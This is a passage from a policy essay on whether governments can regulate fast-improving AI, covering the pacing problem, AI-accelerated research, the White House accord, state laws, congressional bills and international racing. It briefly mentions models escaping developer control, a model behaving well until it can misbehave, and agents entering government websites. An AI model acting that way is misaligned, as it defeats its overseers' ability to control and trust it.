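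There is also a mundane explanation for the break. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this view, the steep line reflects a backlog clearing and should flatten again. That seems at least as plausible as a permanent change of pace. But it would not help legislators much, because a backlog that clears in a few months still produces several years' worth of ordinary improvement before a committee can report.

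### Presidents are faster than parliaments

The pacing problem is mostly a problem about legislatures. Presidents and ministers can act much more quickly, and in 2026 the American government did.

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in April but limited access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, and on June 12 the government cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In July news outlets reported that officials were controlling who could use the most capable models. In August the administration produced a framework for testing such models, but companies take part voluntarily and much of the framework is secret.

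That took about four months, while the AI Act took 39 to go from a proposal to a law in force. In four months, capability grows about 1.5 times if it doubles every seven months, and only doubles at the faster rate. This administration had also come into office promising not to hinder the industry. This all counts against any claim made in 2023 that government was too slow for AI.

However, the government moved this quickly partly by skipping what makes legislation slow. The framework is voluntary, so companies don't have to follow it. Secrecy may be reasonable when the tests involve cyberattacks, but it keeps outsiders from knowing what counts as failing or what happens to a model that fails. A president can also quickly undo a predecessor's order, as Trump did with Biden's.

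The clearest binding step, the June directive, used export controls, a kind of power that Congress had given the executive long before anyone built a frontier model. Similarly, in the thalidomide case, the Food and Drug Administration could refuse an application because an earlier law had given it that job. Executives can act quickly when legislatures have already gone through the slower process of giving them authority. But export controls are an awkward tool for this purpose, because they work well for keeping a model away from foreigners and are much less suited to a model that might misbehave inside the American company that built it.

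Legislatures can also act quickly once something frightens them. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the 1962 drug law within three months of the newspaper stories about Frances Kelsey. Officials had wanted parts of both laws for years, so some proposals were ready. The best hope for overcoming the pacing problem is probably to pass a law that gives an agency general powers over frontier models and lets it work out the details as it learns, though the law would still have to pass before the emergency it is meant to address. The Delphi panel leaned this way too, since 78% thought it important that officials could update the AI Act through secondary rules without reopening the whole law.

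### Does slow adoption buy time?

Another reply is that AI improves quickly, but that this doesn't determine how long governments have to regulate it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products, which all happen at different speeds. They argue that in fields where mistakes can kill people, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations change slowly and existing regulations slow them further.

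Self-driving cars fit this pattern fairly well. Google began its project in 2009, and the company that grew out of it first opened driverless rides to the general public in 2020, in part of one American metropolitan area. If AI in hospitals and power stations follows a similar course, regulation is much less urgent than the growth of time horizons suggests. Regulators would have years to watch how AI is used and fix what goes wrong, and most of them already have authority over the industries concerned.

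Some of the worst dangers from AI don't depend on ordinary adoption. Someone could use AI to attack a hospital's computers even if the hospital had never bought any AI itself. This is a stronger reply to the argument than pointing out how quickly people have taken up AI. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, and say that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But that doesn't weaken the argument much, because most of those people aren't using AI to run things like power stations.

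AI companies can also put a new model to work on their own research the day training ends, without waiting for customers, a product launch or a regulator's approval. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. A model can reach the outside world while its developer is still working on it, as happened in September when OpenAI's agents entered government websites.

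The most important evidence here is about AI speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities inside Anthropic have been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If time horizons also grew twice as fast, their doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half, and they would grow about 35-fold during an 18-month delay instead of 6-fold.

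Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and, like almost everyone else, didn't see the confidential version. The public version discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That reason is understandable, but a legislator who wanted to know how much time was left would have to take much of the answer on trust.

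Narayanan and Kapoor's side can reasonably reply that the gap between benchmarks and useful work exists inside AI companies too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's reports on real tasks done by their own staff's AI tools. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

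Naam's figures are a strong reason not to read METR's chart as a countdown, but they don't rule out acceleration inside the companies. A tool that fails at most long tasks can still save a researcher a great deal of time on short ones. Slow adoption probably gives governments years to deal with AI in medicine, transport and banking, but it gives them much less time to deal with what happens inside a handful of companies. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the European market.

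## Would the rules be strong enough, and enforced?

America's newest rules for what happens inside AI companies are promises made by the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from breaking into other people's systems. They also promised that an internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the monitoring works, and that independent board members would oversee the process and make sure problems get fixed.

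Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, so the list is sensible. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories went slightly further, acknowledging that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of his deputies, Scott Kupor, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI and has fought strict rules for it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted a charter on October 15 that gives it until mid-February to decide how the government should handle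 AI. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and one of those leaders is building a system for reporting breaches and hacks. By the White House's account, nobody at the October meeting discussed new laws or rules.

The task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company can decide how demanding its internal standards will be, and the published list names no test that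 a model has to pass. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

A promise without a penalty can still have some force. Another of Clayton's deputies, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. It might have a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it. The companies also know that this government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June. But both kinds of pressure depend on what the administration wants at the time, and voluntary deadlines don't have a great record. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before a summit the following February, and several missed the date.

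### Who does the testing

If a company's own auditor is too lenient, the obvious backstop is the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

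A closer link to the White House could help the testers, since a president is more likely to act on results that reach his own staff. It could also let a company's standing with the president affect its test results, for better or worse. Congress has never given CAISI the power to refuse a model the way the Food and Drug Administration could refuse thalidomide.

An independent regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that one proposed federal framework's testing requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the agency would have to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute thought government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since they would have roughly five frontier companies to cover. Congress would still have to pay for these testers, and companies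 can offer the same people far more money.

### What happened to the state laws

Several states have gone beyond promises and passed laws. People who argue that industry will capture any regulator usually cite California. Its legislature passed a strong bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 exactly a year later. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also became milder, but through changes to a single bill.

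| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

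SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least about $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. SB 53's strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of what they take in each year. New York's legislature approved penalties of $10 million and $30 million, along with a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul then got the ban removed in negotiations and cut the penalties by 90%.

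Industry lobbying alone may not explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill, but so did some academics with no stake in the companies, partly because they feared it would harm freely available models. Newsom objected that it singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he signed an AI safety law the next year.

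SB 53 is also stronger than its fines suggest. A large developer that breaks its own published safety plan breaks the law, so its promises are binding, unlike those in the White House accord. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But each company writes its own plan, and a cautious lawyer will advise it to promise very little. Illinois has since joined the other two states with its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes that law, like the other two, as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

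### What the money bought

Companies and investors then spent heavily to stop states from regulating AI. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set aside another $65 million for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

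The industry has mostly lost these fights despite its financial advantage. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported a second failure, during a lobbying fight that Forbes had put at $150 million. After the midterms of November 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races. The result is therefore better evidence that the industry's money has limits than that the public wants strict rules.

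Lobbyists probably have more success shaping the details of a bill, which few voters read. Anthropic, the company most associated with asking for regulation, gave Congress its own confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. The bill would override some state laws.

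In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies" and said it had advocated them openly since June. The draft's numbers resemble those in California's legal definition of a catastrophe, but California uses its definition to decide which risks companies must plan for and report, whereas the draft would use it to limit when the government may step in. The term "imminent" is also hard to apply to a model that behaves well until it has the chance to misbehave.

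### The bargain in Congress

For most of 2026, members of Congress were offering federal safety rules in exchange for ending the states' power to make their own. Lawyers call it preemption when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. A violation that lasted a month could have cost $30 million, many times the maximum in the state laws. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*,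 called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption so sweeping that passing the draft unchanged would do more harm than good.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* praised as fast for Congress on any subject. But the bill offered the states a worse trade than the draft had. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that its override of state laws would begin at once and never expire, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to set up. Until then, a law intended to regulate AI could have left it less regulated than before. The group also complained that developers would still have the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

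Senators were negotiating a tougher bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also have overridden state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the floor by mid-September.

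*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. These two bills rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

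The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Europe's law mostly does not regulate internal use. Developers would have to meet government standards and would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also says the bill would include civil penalties and describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

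SAFE is also the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or what goes into building them, and could enforce those limits. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs might cap the computing power used in a training run, which inspectors can measure. Limiting capabilities would address the concern more directly but would be much harder to enforce, because it requires a trustworthy measure of capability, and METR's best-known measure is already unreliable for the strongest models.

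The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as SAFE passed, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month his term ends. By then, models would have had time to improve several-fold, and a different administration would write the standards.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January dies, and its sponsors have to start again. To become law, a bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, so a strong bill is much more likely to reach him. But SAFE has one Republican sponsor and the other two bills have none, and Trump said in November that he opposes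 robust regulation. A law passed in 2027 would probably be a compromise with him, and preemption could easily return as his condition for signing.

### Why a country might not hold back alone

Even a strict American law would bind only one country. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, wrote in June 2026 that he favoured regulating AI but expected the attempt to fail. Rivalry between states is one of the best reasons to expect failure. To see why, suppose that two countries each choose between restraining their AI companies and racing. In the table below, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for country A, and the second is how good it is for country B.

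| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each have gotten if both had restrained.

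The payoff of 4 for racing alone depends on winning the race being worth having. If governments come to believe that a country racing alone would probably lose control of its own AI, the 4 might fall to 2. A would then get 2 from racing regardless of what B does. If *p* is the probability that B restrains, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from restraint, which is more than 2 whenever *p* is above one half. So each country would hold back if it thought the other probably would. Persuading governments of the danger changes the payoffs, but they also need some way to check on each other.

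Governments do seem to think in terms of the first table. Trump's condition for guardrails was that they not leave America far behind China. Even friendly governments compete over access, since the United States has asked to test new models before Britain does. (There is a more innocent explanation, which is that most of the companies are American.)

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that restraint would disadvantage America less than the table implies. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, and could steal American models and methods. If American development slowed, China would have less to copy, so it would slow down too. This seems right while China is behind and depends on copying, but a long enough pause would give its companies time to catch up through their own research.

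States have also agreed to limits on dangerous technologies before, and have generally kept to them better when they could check on each other. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which were harder to verify. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with an enormous secret weapons programme.

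Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, but easier than limits on biological weapons. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so a large project is hard to hide. But inspectors can't tell from outside what the chips are computing, and better methods keep reducing how many a developer needs. The chips themselves are also hard to track. In the first week of December, members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips that had allegedly gone to China through another company despite export controls, and he said he hadn't known.

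### Governments as part of the problem

Many people doubt the assumption made so far, that more regulation would make people safer. Strict safety rules helped to make nuclear power slow and expensive to build in the United States, and power companies burned more coal instead, which killed people through air pollution. A badly designed AI law could similarly block useful medical research while missing the systems that matter, or burden small companies so heavily that only the largest ones could afford to comply. It could also use up the political will for a better law. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft would close off stronger regulation in this way.

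Some governments may also want powerful AI for themselves. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department held that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses what it buys, which is a reasonable principle in a democracy. But in this case the government opposed a restriction that the company wanted.

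The powers in the December bills could be abused. Officials who can block any model can also decide who gets it, and evaluators placed inside a company to look for dangerous abilities will be the first in government to learn about useful ones. Court review, published standards, and keeping the regulator separate from the people who want the technology would make abuse harder. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted American nuclear power and policed its safety until 1974, when Congress broke it up because it was policing safety badly. All three bills would put the new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business.
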